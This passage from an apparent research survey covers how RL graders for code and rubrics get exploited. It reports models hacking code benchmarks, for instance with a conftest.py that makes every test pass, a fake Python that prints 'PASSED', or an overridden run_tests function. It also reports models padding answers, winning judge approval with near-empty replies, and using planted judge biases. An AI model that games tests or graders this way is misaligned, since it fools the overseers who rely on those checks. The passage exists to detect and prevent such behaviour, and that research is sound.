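Other audits of code benchmarks report faults in anywhere from a few percent of tasks to nearly all of them, partly because they look for different errors. Two more groups searched for wrong work that graders accept. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, an agent that reads a benchmark's code and writes an exploit for it. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, wrote new tests for requirements that passing attempts might have missed, and kept a test only if the gold patch passed it.

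OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified looked for the opposite error, correct work that graders reject. The same error was the main finding of OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026), an audit of the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Two other groups then published repaired benchmarks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents one, and *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a repaired version of Terminal-Bench 2.0.

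| Audit | Result | Error it mainly measured |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | 323 of 1,968 command-line tasks had an exploit | Wrong work accepted |
| Wang and colleagues | Near-perfect scores on 9 of 10 benchmarks without solving any task | Wrong work accepted |
| Yao and colleagues | 34.4% of 4,487 passing attempts failed a requirement | Wrong work accepted |
| OpenAI, SWE-bench Verified | 59.4% of 138 hard tasks were flawed | Correct work rejected |
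| OpenAI, SWE-Bench Pro | About 30% of 731 tasks were broken | Correct work rejected |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 of 731 tasks repaired or retired | Correct work rejected |
| Buchanan and colleagues | 28 of 89 tasks repaired | Correct work rejected |

Researchers sometimes confuse the two errors. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as evidence that flawed tests can pass incorrect solutions, but OpenAI found that the tests fail correct ones. The two errors need different fixes. Accepting more correct solutions usually means loosening a test or clarifying the instructions, while rejecting more incorrect ones means adding or tightening tests.

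### Exploits of one task and of a whole benchmark

Even audits for the same error can produce very different results. Zhong and colleagues found exploits for 13 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, while BenchJack could exploit nearly all 89.

Zhong and colleagues gave three models the instructions for each task and asked them to pass the task without solving it. The models couldn't see the grader's code and mostly found weaknesses in individual tasks. One task required setting up a virtual screen that supports three resolutions. One exploit replaced the program that reports the resolutions with a script that prints the expected text. An LLM judge decided which passing attempts were exploits, and the researchers found no false alarms in the 49 environments they checked by hand.

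BenchJack instead looks for weaknesses in the software that all the tasks share. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent can add a nine-line `conftest.py` file, which the testing program loads automatically, and use it to change every test result to a pass. A flaw like this makes almost every task hackable, and fixing it can require a redesign, such as moving the grader out of the agent's container. When Wang and colleagues patched the benchmarks without redesigning them, BenchJack soon found ways around many of the patches.

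The number of hackable command-line tasks is uncertain. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) published the same group's exploits but listed 331 hackable tasks instead of 323. It also shows that the total of 1,968 tasks includes 108 duplicates. Zeng and colleagues later reported 409 hackable tasks out of 1,860, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal-Bench 2.0. But all three papers report the same 3,632 exploit runs, so the increase may come from a different way of counting tasks, not from stronger attacks.

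### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI audited SWE-Bench Pro in two reviews, one by AI agents with a researcher making the final judgement, and one by software engineers, five of whom checked each suspicious task. The first review classed 200 tasks as broken, and the engineers classed 249. Tests that missed part of the required behaviour were the main problem in only 4.1 percent of the benchmark according to the first review and 9.4 percent according to the engineers. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified.

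Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. Sorted by the error they cause, the 480 tasks break down as follows:

- In 403, a correct solution could fail because of an unstated requirement, a contradiction or a fault in the grading software.
- In 56, the instructions gave away part of the answer, or weak tests accepted incomplete work.
- The other 21 had miscellaneous problems, or no confirmed defect at all.

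For 223 of the 480 tasks, the only task-specific change was to the grading files, often to run just the relevant tests instead of the project's whole collection, so the 480 is not a count of hopelessly broken tasks.

One typical repair clarified the instructions for a task that asked for software to list the applications on a Mac. Agents reported an application as "Sample.app", but the hidden test expected "Sample". None of the original test runs had passed. After the engineers added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending, all five systems the researchers retested solved the task.

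The engineers never changed a test to match the instructions. To check a rewritten instruction, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text alone. The researchers kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They also moved the final grading to a clean container, because under the old system an agent could replace Python with a script that printed "PASSED" and get full marks.

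After this work, Rajan attacked 100 of the 642 remaining tasks and found exploits for 23. One passing patch was supposed to rewrite search queries but contained only a table of the 16 queries in the tests. The repair had focused on correct solutions that failed the tests, and its engineers added only one new check, so many such gaps remained.

The repair of Terminal-Bench 2.0 left similar gaps in its tests. Most of the problems Buchanan and colleagues fixed were mismatches between instructions and tests, changes in outside software, or overly tight time and memory limits. Rajan found four wrong solutions among 142 passing attempts on the original benchmark, and the repaired version fixes none of the faults that let them pass.

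### When a different answer is a wrong answer

Yao and colleagues rejected 43.5 percent of the passing attempts they examined on DeepSWE, a benchmark whose designers wrote its tests from scratch to avoid weak ones. Rajan also examined passing attempts on DeepSWE and rejected 0.9 percent.

The two studies' raw findings may be much closer than that. Of the 1,344 patches that Rajan probed, 542, or 40 percent, differed from the reference solution on a requirement stated in the instructions. Two models then screened the differences and agreed that 47 of the patches were wrong. A stricter review by a model confirmed 12 of those, dismissed 20 as harmless and left 15 undecided. The studies used different models and attempts, but much of the gap probably comes from how strictly each judged a difference. Running two programs can show that they behave differently, but someone still has to decide whether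 the task permits the difference.

Attacks can also miss faults that simpler tests find. Rajan tested 40 graders for scientific tasks by damaging correct outputs in known ways, such as multiplying the values or shuffling the rows. Five graders accepted clearly wrong results, including one that gave full marks to a table whose key values were all "not a number". Single-attempt attacks by Sonnet 5.5 had not exploited any of the five.

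### What the checks cost

Attacks and probes cost far less than training. Rajan spent $1.43 on Sonnet 4's attack on the first 50 tasks, or about 3 cents per task. The Sonnet 5.5 attacks and the probes that checked the exploits cost $14.36. Probing the 873 SWE-smith patches cost $45.88, or about 5 cents each. These amounts cover only model usage, not Rajan's time or the computers that ran the tests. By comparison, Erdil and colleagues estimated that the rollouts for a single task in one training run cost $480.

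More thorough searches cost more. Zhong and colleagues spent about $5,000 on models for all their repairs and evaluations, and the KernelBench experiments also used eight graphics processors for about two days. A cheaper version of TestJack, which audits a few attempts per task and reuses the resulting tests on the others, cost $4,037 for three benchmarks. It found 72 percent of the failures that the full audit found, but only about half of the attempts it rejected also failed the full audit.

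The 23 engineers who worked on SWE-Bench Pro spent 404 hours, or about 33 minutes for each of the original 731 tasks. At an assumed $100 an hour, that comes to about $55 per task, well below the $200 to $2,000 that people in the industry say a training task costs.

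## Testing rubrics and the models that apply them

Testers can show that a code patch is wrong by running it, but they need a rubric and an LLM judge to score a medical explanation. Either the rubric or the judge can be faulty, and the two need different checks.

### From criteria to a score

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual way to combine the judge's verdicts. Each criterion has a weight, positive for something the answer should do and negative for something it should avoid:

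reward = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of the weights of negative criteria not met) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

Suppose someone asks how to treat a small burn from a hot pan. The model's answer recommends 20 minutes under cool running water and lists the signs that call for a doctor. It doesn't mention ice or butter.

| Criterion | Weight | Correct verdict | Judge's verdict |
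|---|---|---|---|
| Advises cooling the burn under running water and warns against ice | 5 | Not met | Met |
| Explains when to see a doctor | 3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends putting butter on the burn | −2 | Not met | Not met |

The answer meets only half of the first criterion, so it should earn no points for that criterion and get a reward of (0 + 3 + 2) ÷ 10 = 0.5. The judge instead gives the criterion full credit, which raises the reward to 1. A better answer that also warns against ice gets 1 too, so training doesn't favour it. If the designer splits the criterion into one worth 3 points for water and one worth 2 for the warning against ice, the incomplete answer gets 0.8 and the complete one gets 1.

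Suppose a third answer meets every positive criterion but also tells the reader to burst any blisters, which is bad advice. A perfect judge would still give it a score of 1, because no criterion covers blisters. A tester can find the judge's mistake about ice by checking its verdicts one by one, but to find the missing criterion, the tester has to assess whether the high-scoring answers are good without relying on the rubric.

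### A weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for both faults. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge in some runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in others. Three frontier models from different companies served as a reference panel. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of the medical criteria and 76 percent of the science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92 percent of each.

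Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria the judge had started giving credit for since the last check. They calculated what share of this new credit, by weight, all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, that share rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend.

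A judge that was right on 83 percent of medical criteria before training ended up wrong about most of the new credit it gave. The strong judge's lead of 9 to 16 points in agreement became a roughly sevenfold difference in false credits. Each combination of judge and subject was run only once, but the pattern also appeared with two larger models.

The model trained with the weak judge eventually got worse by an outside measure also. Its score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

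The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 false credits, which fell into three groups of similar size:

- In 36 percent, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them.
- In 35 percent, the judge gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state.
- In 29 percent, the answer covered the right topic or a related idea without making the required claim.

The proportions were almost the same for both judges. Both already had instructions to accept a criterion only if the answer met every part of it, so adding that instruction is not enough to fix the problem.

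### What the rubric leaves out

For the medical run with the strong judge, the panel also compared the trained model's answers with the original model's. When the panel used the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts. When the same three models judged without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4 percent. They rated the trained model's answers higher for completeness but lower for everything else:

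| Rating without the rubric, out of 7 | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 |

About 90 percent of the rubric's total weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Less than 9 percent rewarded correctness or the absence of unwanted content. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters and the number of incorrect claims rose. The distribution of the weights is a likely cause, but the evidence is only a correlation because nobody retrained the model with different weights. A reviewer can add up the two kinds of weight before training, and has reason to be suspicious of a rubric that almost never deducts marks.

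Overall quality fell less than half as much with the strong judge as with the weak judge, but it still fell. A judge that follows the rubric faithfully can't deduct marks for a fault that no criterion mentions.

However, the comparison without the rubric wasn't neutral, because its instructions told the judges to score conciseness and to rate a long answer with several errors below a short, accurate one. No people made these comparisons either. On HealthBench questions, the panel's ratings of overall quality also fell, but only by about a quarter of a point.

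### Biases planted in a judge

In an ordinary training run, several biases may affect the judge at once, and nobody knows the true quality of each answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) addressed these problems in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by introducing one known bias at a time. In their test environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against the rubric and a second checks for a particular feature, which adds 0.5 to the reward if present. Because the two scores are recorded separately, researchers can see when the model starts earning the bonus at the expense of the task.

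They planted four biases in each of two kinds of task, following instructions and answering medical questions. The model, Qwen3-4B, exploited six of the eight:

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio early in training | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
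| A particular format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |
| Blessing phrases | Instructions | – | Not exploited |
| A particular format | Medical | – | Not exploited |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in successful and unsuccessful answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful answers. Within each task, the model exploited a bias sooner if the feature had a higher odds ratio, presumably because training on the task was already reinforcing the feature. Three biases per task are too few to establish a rule, but a team could calculate the same ratio from an untrained model's answers.

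Once exploitation began, the share of answers with the rewarded feature rose by at least 40 percent over the next 100 steps for every bias except the format bias. Qwen3-4B produced that format only 66 percent of the time when asked directly, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features.

A bias that takes longer to appear isn't necessarily less harmful. The model trained on medical questions with the self-praise bonus scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without a planted bias and 42.8 before any training. A pilot run of 300 steps would have ended before the model began to exploit self-praise in either task.

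Wang and colleagues also tested whether AI agents could find the step where exploitation began from the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores alone. Their own agent detected the exploitation in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step were off by an average of 20 steps. Claude Code, a general programming agent, was off by an average of 33 to 70 steps, depending on the model it used. Two simpler monitors that examined each step in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test could not measure false alarms. Such detectors also need training logs, so they can check a pilot run but not a reward that hasn't been used in training.

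### Near-empty answers that win reward

Some natural biases are cruder than the planted ones. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The model was submitting only openings such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge was accepting them. The judge had a reference answer to compare them with, so its task was simpler than applying a rubric.

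The researchers then gave ten near-empty answers, including a blank space and a colon, to a range of judges on five sets of questions:

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for any answer and question set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Judge retrained by Zhao and colleagues (7B) | 0.1% | 2.9% |

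The judge was retrained on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 model answers that had been cut down to their first sentence and labelled as wrong. The retrained judge agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did, so it hadn't simply become stricter about everything.

Other remedies were less reliable. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority of five votes lowered the average for Qwen2.5-72B to 50.9 percent, but raised it for the 7B version from 12.6 to 40.4 percent. Removing the question from the judge's prompt worked much better for mathematics, cutting the 72B model's error rate on one set of school problems from 87.6 percent to zero. But judges often need the question to grade answers on other subjects.

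Some judges still have this weakness. In a later test, reported in *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025), researchers added meaningless tokens to realistic wrong answers. Judges built on Qwen and Gemma models mostly still rejected these answers, but those built on Llama models often accepted them. Any team can repeat the simpler test with near-empty answers on its own judge without paying for labels, because every such answer should fail.

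### Agreement with experts

The most direct check on a judge is to have experts grade the same answers against the same criteria. Researchers often report the result as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts graded answers from six models to 50 legal tasks. The judge model agreed with them on 79 percent of rubric items, with a kappa of 0.59. These figures imply that chance would have produced about 50 percent agreement. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports 89 percent agreement and a kappa of 0.76 on 664 items. Two of that paper's authors graded the answers, but the answers came from different stages of training, so some came from a model already trained on the judge's scores.

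An ordinary agreement test can make a weak judge look acceptable. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts, using a score that weights passes and fails equally. The strong judge scored about 80 out of 100 in both subjects, and the weak one scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. The test ranked the judges correctly, but hardly anyone would have guessed from such a small gap that the weak judge would give seven times as many false credits. The experts had graded answers from older models that weren't trained to satisfy either judge.

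Expert checks matter most when the criteria are subjective. According to *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), five LLM judges reached 88 percent of the level of agreement between people on a factual rubric, but only 58 and 66 percent on two subjective ones.

### Bad answers written to score well

Training pushes a model toward answers that score high, so a tester can look for bad answers that score high before training starts. *RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this search for rubrics written by a language model. One language model writes an answer intended to get full marks despite a serious defect, and a different model judges it. If the judge gives the answer full marks and the first model confirms the defect in a separate check, the first model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and the first model approves the new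 criteria in a final review.

In one example, an answer names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the capital's name, so the answer got full marks until a revision added a check on the continent.

The researchers measured the effect on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. The unrevised rubrics scored the better answer higher 70.1 percent of the time, counting ties as half, and the revised ones did so 77.1 percent of the time. When the system wrote sample answers without trying to exploit the rubric, the figure was only 72.8 percent, so most of the gain came from the attacks. The revised rubrics also gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons after actual training, which is more direct evidence than the other checks on rubrics have. One weakness is that, unlike Rajan's gold-patch check for code, the method never confirms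 that a known good answer still gets full marks.

In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) attacked rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence can't answer. One question asked for the exact probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, but the evidence included no prevention trials. The generated rubric gave full marks for "0.0%", as if a lack of trials showed that the drug had no effect. An attacking model gave that answer and got 100 points, while an honest answer that the evidence was insufficient got 36.

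On 150 such tasks, attacks succeeded against 8 to 26 percent of the rubrics, depending on which of eleven models had written them. An attack succeeded if it scored at least as high as the honest answer while making claims the evidence didn't support. On the 45 hardest tasks, even the best model's rubrics failed 36 percent of the time, but rubrics written to match the known limits of the evidence never did. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rates of three of them, but 22 to 49 percent of their rubrics for the hard tasks still failed.

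These rates depend heavily on which model judges whether an answer is dishonest. When Qin and colleagues changed only the judging model, the success rate of the same 45 attacks ranged from 33 to 76 percent. A team that uses this check should read the successful attacks instead of relying on the rate.

Testers who attack the rubric won't find every weakness in the judge. For example, a model in training, rather than a tester, produced the nonsense that fooled Gaia2's judge.

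### Pairs that differ only in length or tone

A tester can take an answer, pad it or make its tone warmer without changing its content, and check whether the score changes. If the padded version scores higher in at least 60 of 100 pairs in which the scores differ, the judge probably favours length, because an unbiased judge would produce that result only about 3 percent of the time.

Moon and colleagues' experiment with misleading code comments shows that editing an answer can reveal a judge's bias. A rubric may reduce such bias. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that longer answers didn't score higher when judges followed a rubric, although it compared different answers rather than edited versions of the same one.

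In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, longer answers tended to satisfy more of the criteria that reward including particular content, so even a judge with no preference for length would have rewarded them. A test that pairs answers with the same content but different lengths would also have missed much of this pressure toward length. To detect it, the tester has to add relevant but unnecessary material instead of empty padding.

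None of these studies compared a model trained with a judge that had passed a paired test to one trained with a judge that had failed it, so they don't show how much the test helps. But CHERRL shows that a model can exploit a preference for tone within 70 steps, and a reward for one of ChatGPT's personalities favoured the wrong style in a released product.

### A second judge from another family

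A second judge is useful because models tend to favour their own work. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this with criteria that a program could check, such as whether an answer contained commas or code passed a test. GPT-5 judged about 97 percent of the code criteria correctly, but it was about 20 times as likely to pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. Most of the other judges had a much smaller bias. A panel of judges from five model families reduced the bias without eliminating it. On HealthBench, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points.

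The best evidence for using a second judge comes from how its scores change during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade test answers every 20 steps. Claude's score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising, to 72 percent. On science questions, Claude's score fell 22 points from its peak. A consistently stricter judge would give lower scores throughout, but strictness alone wouldn't make its scores fall while the other judge's rose.

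Claude cost 20 times as much per token, so the researchers used it only for periodic checks. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely the model was to produce those answers without it. In all four main runs, this gap was smallest within 100 steps of when the panel's score peaked.

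Agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are right, because they can share a bias. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that giving judges the same rubric structure was enough to restore 62 percent of their total agreement.

### One requirement per criterion

*Chasing the Tail* (2025) includes guidance that each criterion should test one thing. For example, a rubric should use separate criteria to check whether an answer names George Washington as the first US president and whether it mentions his two terms. Each criterion should also contain the information needed to check the answer, so "names Ottawa as Canada's capital" is better than "names Canada's capital".

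The burn example shows why limiting each criterion to one requirement should help. In a third of the false credits in Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the judge had ignored at least one condition of a criterion that had two or more. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) also found that complex criteria tended to lower agreement between judges and people, while examples and context raised it. RubricArmor also limits each criterion to one requirement, but its experiments didn't test that rule separately.

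Splitting up the judge's work in other ways has had mixed results. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges grade each medical criterion in a separate request, agreement with experts changed by less than 1.5 points. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that on two datasets, judging a whole answer was more accurate than judging its claims one at a time, by up to 15.5 points, mostly because it handled partly supported answers better. On a third dataset, judging the claims separately was at least as accurate.

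Rewriting criteria until judges agree is riskier, because the judges may agree on the wrong interpretation. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a model clarify the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and casual dialogue, neither measure improved enough to meet the standard the researchers had set in advance.

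## Small training runs before the large one

Unlike tests on fixed answers, a pilot run can show, at least in part, which answers training will make common. The team trains on the real tasks with the real grader, but uses a smaller model, fewer tasks or fewer steps than in the full run. Some pilots take half an hour and cost less than a dollar, while others occupy several expensive processors for hours.

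### Reading a pilot run

The team plots the average reward at each step next to a measure of quality that plays no part in the reward. For the `median` task, this could be a hundred extra tests. For medical answers, it could be a stronger judge or a doctor's marks.

| Reward | Independent measure | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | The model is learning the task |
| Rises | Stays flat or falls | The model is learning to exploit the grader |
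| Reaches the maximum almost at once | Stays flat | The tasks are too easy, or the grader accepts nearly everything |
| Stays near zero | Stays flat | The tasks are too hard, or the grader rejects correct work |

Someone then reads the highest-scoring rollouts, starting with those that did badly on the independent measure. Not all of these are exploits. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* compared deliberately insecure graders with a secure one in training runs. Many of the answers that only the insecure graders accepted were genuine attempts that contained bugs.

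A reviewer should check the model's work as well as its reasoning. In a follow-up study, EleutherAI trained a model on examples of exploits and searched its reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". Early in training, 35 of 56 successful exploits had no such word in the reasoning, compared with 32 of 192 later. The early exploits looked like accidents, so a reviewer searching the reasoning for signs of intent would have missed most of them.

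### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling tests a reward function without any training, so it takes less compute than a small training run. The model writes n answers to each prompt, and the tester keeps the one with the highest reward and scores it on the independent measure. If the reward keeps rising with n while the independent score falls, training on that reward will probably lower the independent score too. One set of 64 answers per prompt is enough to estimate the result for every smaller n.

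Researchers describe how far this selection moves from the starting model with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the chosen answers, of the natural logarithm of how many times more likely the selection makes each answer. The unit is the nat. For best-of-n the usual formula is:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n

With n = 64, the formula gives 4.16 − 0.98, or about 3.2 nats, so selection makes a typical chosen answer about 24 times as likely. With n = 1,000, it gives only 5.9 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula gives an upper limit on the distance and isn't always exact. For example, the distance is zero for a model that always writes the same answer, however many samples the tester takes.

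Best-of-n works best with graders that give many different scores, such as rubrics and reward models. With a pass-or-fail grader, all the accepted answers tie, so the tester learns little more than by checking accepted answers at random. Best-of-n is also unlikely to find an exploit that the model rarely writes. A set of 64 answers has a 47 percent chance of containing an exploit that appears in 1 percent of answers, but only a 0.6 percent chance if the exploit appears in 0.01 percent.

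### When a higher reward means worse work

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning to study overoptimization, the stage at which raising the reward further makes the output worse. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimised GPT-3 models against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the large model.

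The true reward first rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that best-of-n followed this curve:

true reward = d(α − βd)

Here α describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimization lowers it. The true reward peaks at d = α ÷ 2β. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

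Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The true reward peaks at 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples per prompt. At 64 samples the true reward is still rising, so a best-of-64 trial would end just before it started to fall. The true reward returns to its starting level at 16 nats, which best-of-n would need 24 million samples per prompt to reach.

Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d), and used far more KL to achieve the same improvement. A team therefore can't use the distance at which best-of-n starts to do harm as a limit for training. The relationship between the reward and the true reward was more similar for the two methods, although reinforcement learning lagged at first and reached a higher peak. Best-of-n results can therefore suggest roughly what reward should make a team suspicious, but not at which step training will reach it.

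Gao and colleagues also compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The true reward peaked at almost the same distance for both, which is encouraging for using small models as pilots. However, both models came from the same family and were graded by a reward model, so the result may not hold for a grading program with a loophole that takes skill to find.

More preference data delayed the decline, but Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K the KL limit on training, the achievable improvement grows roughly as:

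√(the smaller of ln M and K)

The proof treats choosing an answer as picking the best of many random numbers using pairwise comparisons. Allowing more KL divergence stops helping once it reaches about ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Beyond that point, training may exploit the reward model's mistakes. The formula closely fitted experiments that used up to 300,000 comparisons and treated a 70-billion-parameter reward model's judgments as correct. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful limit by only 2.3 nats, which is also how much KL divergence best-of-n adds when n grows tenfold.

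### Predicting the damage from the grader's faults

A pilot would be more useful if a team could combine it with tests of the grader to predict what a full run will do. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a task whose true score can be computed exactly. In the task, a set of rules decides whether an AI agent may use a tool, based on ten features such as the user's role and the type of tool. The model has to explain a decision by naming the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can work out every correct explanation. The true score falls if the model leaves out a relevant feature or names an irrelevant one.

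The researchers built seven kinds of grader, each with one fault. Before training, they ran the graders on pairs of explanations of known quality and counted how often the worse one got the higher score, counting ties as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each grader. The model's true score was 0.731 at the start, and training with a perfect grader raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

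| Fault in the grader | How often the worse explanation won | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Checks the decision but not the reasons | 50.4% | 0.714 |
| Checks only that the named features are enough to settle the decision | 20.8% | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14.3% | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Ignores irrelevant features | 13.2% | 0.692 |
| Relies on an LLM to read the explanation | 9.0% | 0.865 |
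| Uses rules with one missing | 2.3–4.2% | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Can't tell some related features apart | 3.0% | 0.844 and 0.806 |

(The LLM's 9.0 percent comes from a different set of explanations.)

The four graders that most often ranked explanations wrongly were the ones that made the model worse, though in different ways. Two didn't penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one example from late in training, it named eight features when only three had determined the decision. A third grader checked only the decision and gave nearly every rollout full marks, so the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. The fourth misread explanations at random, which weakened the training signal.

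The LLM judge shows why how well a grader ranks explanations matters more than the level of its scores. Early in training, the judge's average score was 0.884 when the true average was 0.731, and the researchers informally expected the model to exploit the judge. But the judge ranked explanations well, and training with it worked about as well as training with the perfect grader.

Arunkumar and colleagues summarised the results in a formula:

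damage ≈ b × ranking error × share of steps with any training signal

The test before training gives the ranking error, and a short pilot gives the share of useful steps. b was 1.81 for graders that scored too generously on average and 0.77 for those that scored too harshly, so generous errors did about 2.3 times as much harm. A generous grader can reward bad habits that the model can learn, whereas a harsh one mostly fails to reward good work.

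The formula failed to predict the size of the damage when the researchers repeated the experiment with different training software and models. If a generous grader has a ranking error of 0.2 and half the steps carry a signal, the original formula predicts a loss of 0.18, but the value of b from the repeat gives only 0.06. None of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. Generous errors again did more harm, by a factor of 3.2, but with so few runs the true factor could be anywhere from 1 to 10.

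Egashira and colleagues found a similar imbalance in arithmetic, but it doesn't always hold. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school mathematics problems, in which randomly rejecting correct answers did more harm than randomly accepting wrong ones. Because the errors were random, they contained no consistent pattern for the model to learn.

An independent measure can miss the same fault as the grader. When Arunkumar and colleagues tested their models on real access rules, one of the models that had learned to pad its answers still named nearly every feature. It got the highest overall score because those rules happened to favour long lists, so a pilot run judged by that score would have looked successful.

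### Exploits that are rare at the start

A model can learn an exploit that testers would almost never see in its answers before training. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, built an environment with such an exploit from LeetCode programming problems. The grader calls `run_tests`, a function that contains the tests. If the model's answer defines its own function with that name, the grader runs that one instead. The prompt includes the name but doesn't state that the model can replace the function.

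Before training, Qwen3-4B exploited this loophole, or tried to, in 0.09 percent of its answers. It began exploiting it regularly after 80 to 100 training steps. By step 200, it passed about 79 percent of test problems only because it had replaced the tests. In another 14 percent, it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. The same model trained without the loophole almost never replaced the tests.

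If the untrained model makes an attempt in 0.09 percent of its answers, a tester who samples 64 answers has a 94 percent chance of seeing no attempts. At the same rate, training with 256 answers per step produces about 18 attempts in the first 80 steps. If one of these is the only success in a group of 16, GRPO gives it an advantage of about +3.9. A 50-step pilot would still have missed the problem. The researchers' 200-step runs took about three hours on four high-end processors.

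Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from a company that provides tools for reinforcement learning, measured how an exploit's starting frequency affects its growth. The researchers asked a 1-billion-parameter model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded one particular word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
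|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 |

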